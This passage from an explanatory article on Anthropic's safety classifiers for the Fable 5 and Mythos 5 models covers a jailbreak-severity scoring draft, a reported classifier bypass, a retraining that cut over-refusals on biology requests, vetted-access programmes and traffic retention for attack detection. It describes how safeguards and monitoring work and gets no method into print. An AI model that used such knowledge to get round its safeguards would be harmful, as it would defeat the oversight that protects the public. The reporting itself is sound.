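- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

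Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would now rate level 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the bypass in Amazon's report would also be at level 0. The draft, which Anthropic helped write, thus supports Anthropic's side of the dispute. Measuring harm against existing tools is reasonable, but scoring a technique requires knowing what it can do, and a government that has just learned of a bypass may not know that yet.

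### Fewer biology fallbacks and more access for vetted users

On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic announced a classifier update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to a newer model, Opus 5.

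Anthropic achieved this mainly by changing what the classifier was supposed to block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests but did not report a miss rate, so the effect on false negatives is unclear.

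Better training can't resolve every case, because the same request may come from a drug researcher or a poisoner. Anthropic cites captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program therefore gives approved professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and a similar programme covers cybersecurity. Like sender reputation in email, these programmes let the operator treat identical text differently depending on who sent it.

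Anthropic also started keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Batch-level monitoring requires such records, but Anthropic acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers.

Fable 5.1, released in September, had stronger cybersecurity skills, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again. The new safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones can allow both a wider margin and fewer false positives. Anthropic had also changed its rules to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, so the classifier was no longer meant to stop much of what the June bypass had produced.

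Outsiders struggle to measure such improvements. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so any test run with them on measures a system that may change. Researchers who tested Perspective had the same problem.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for general users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had recently expanded both verification programmes, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could now apply for Mythos 5.2. In June, only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5.
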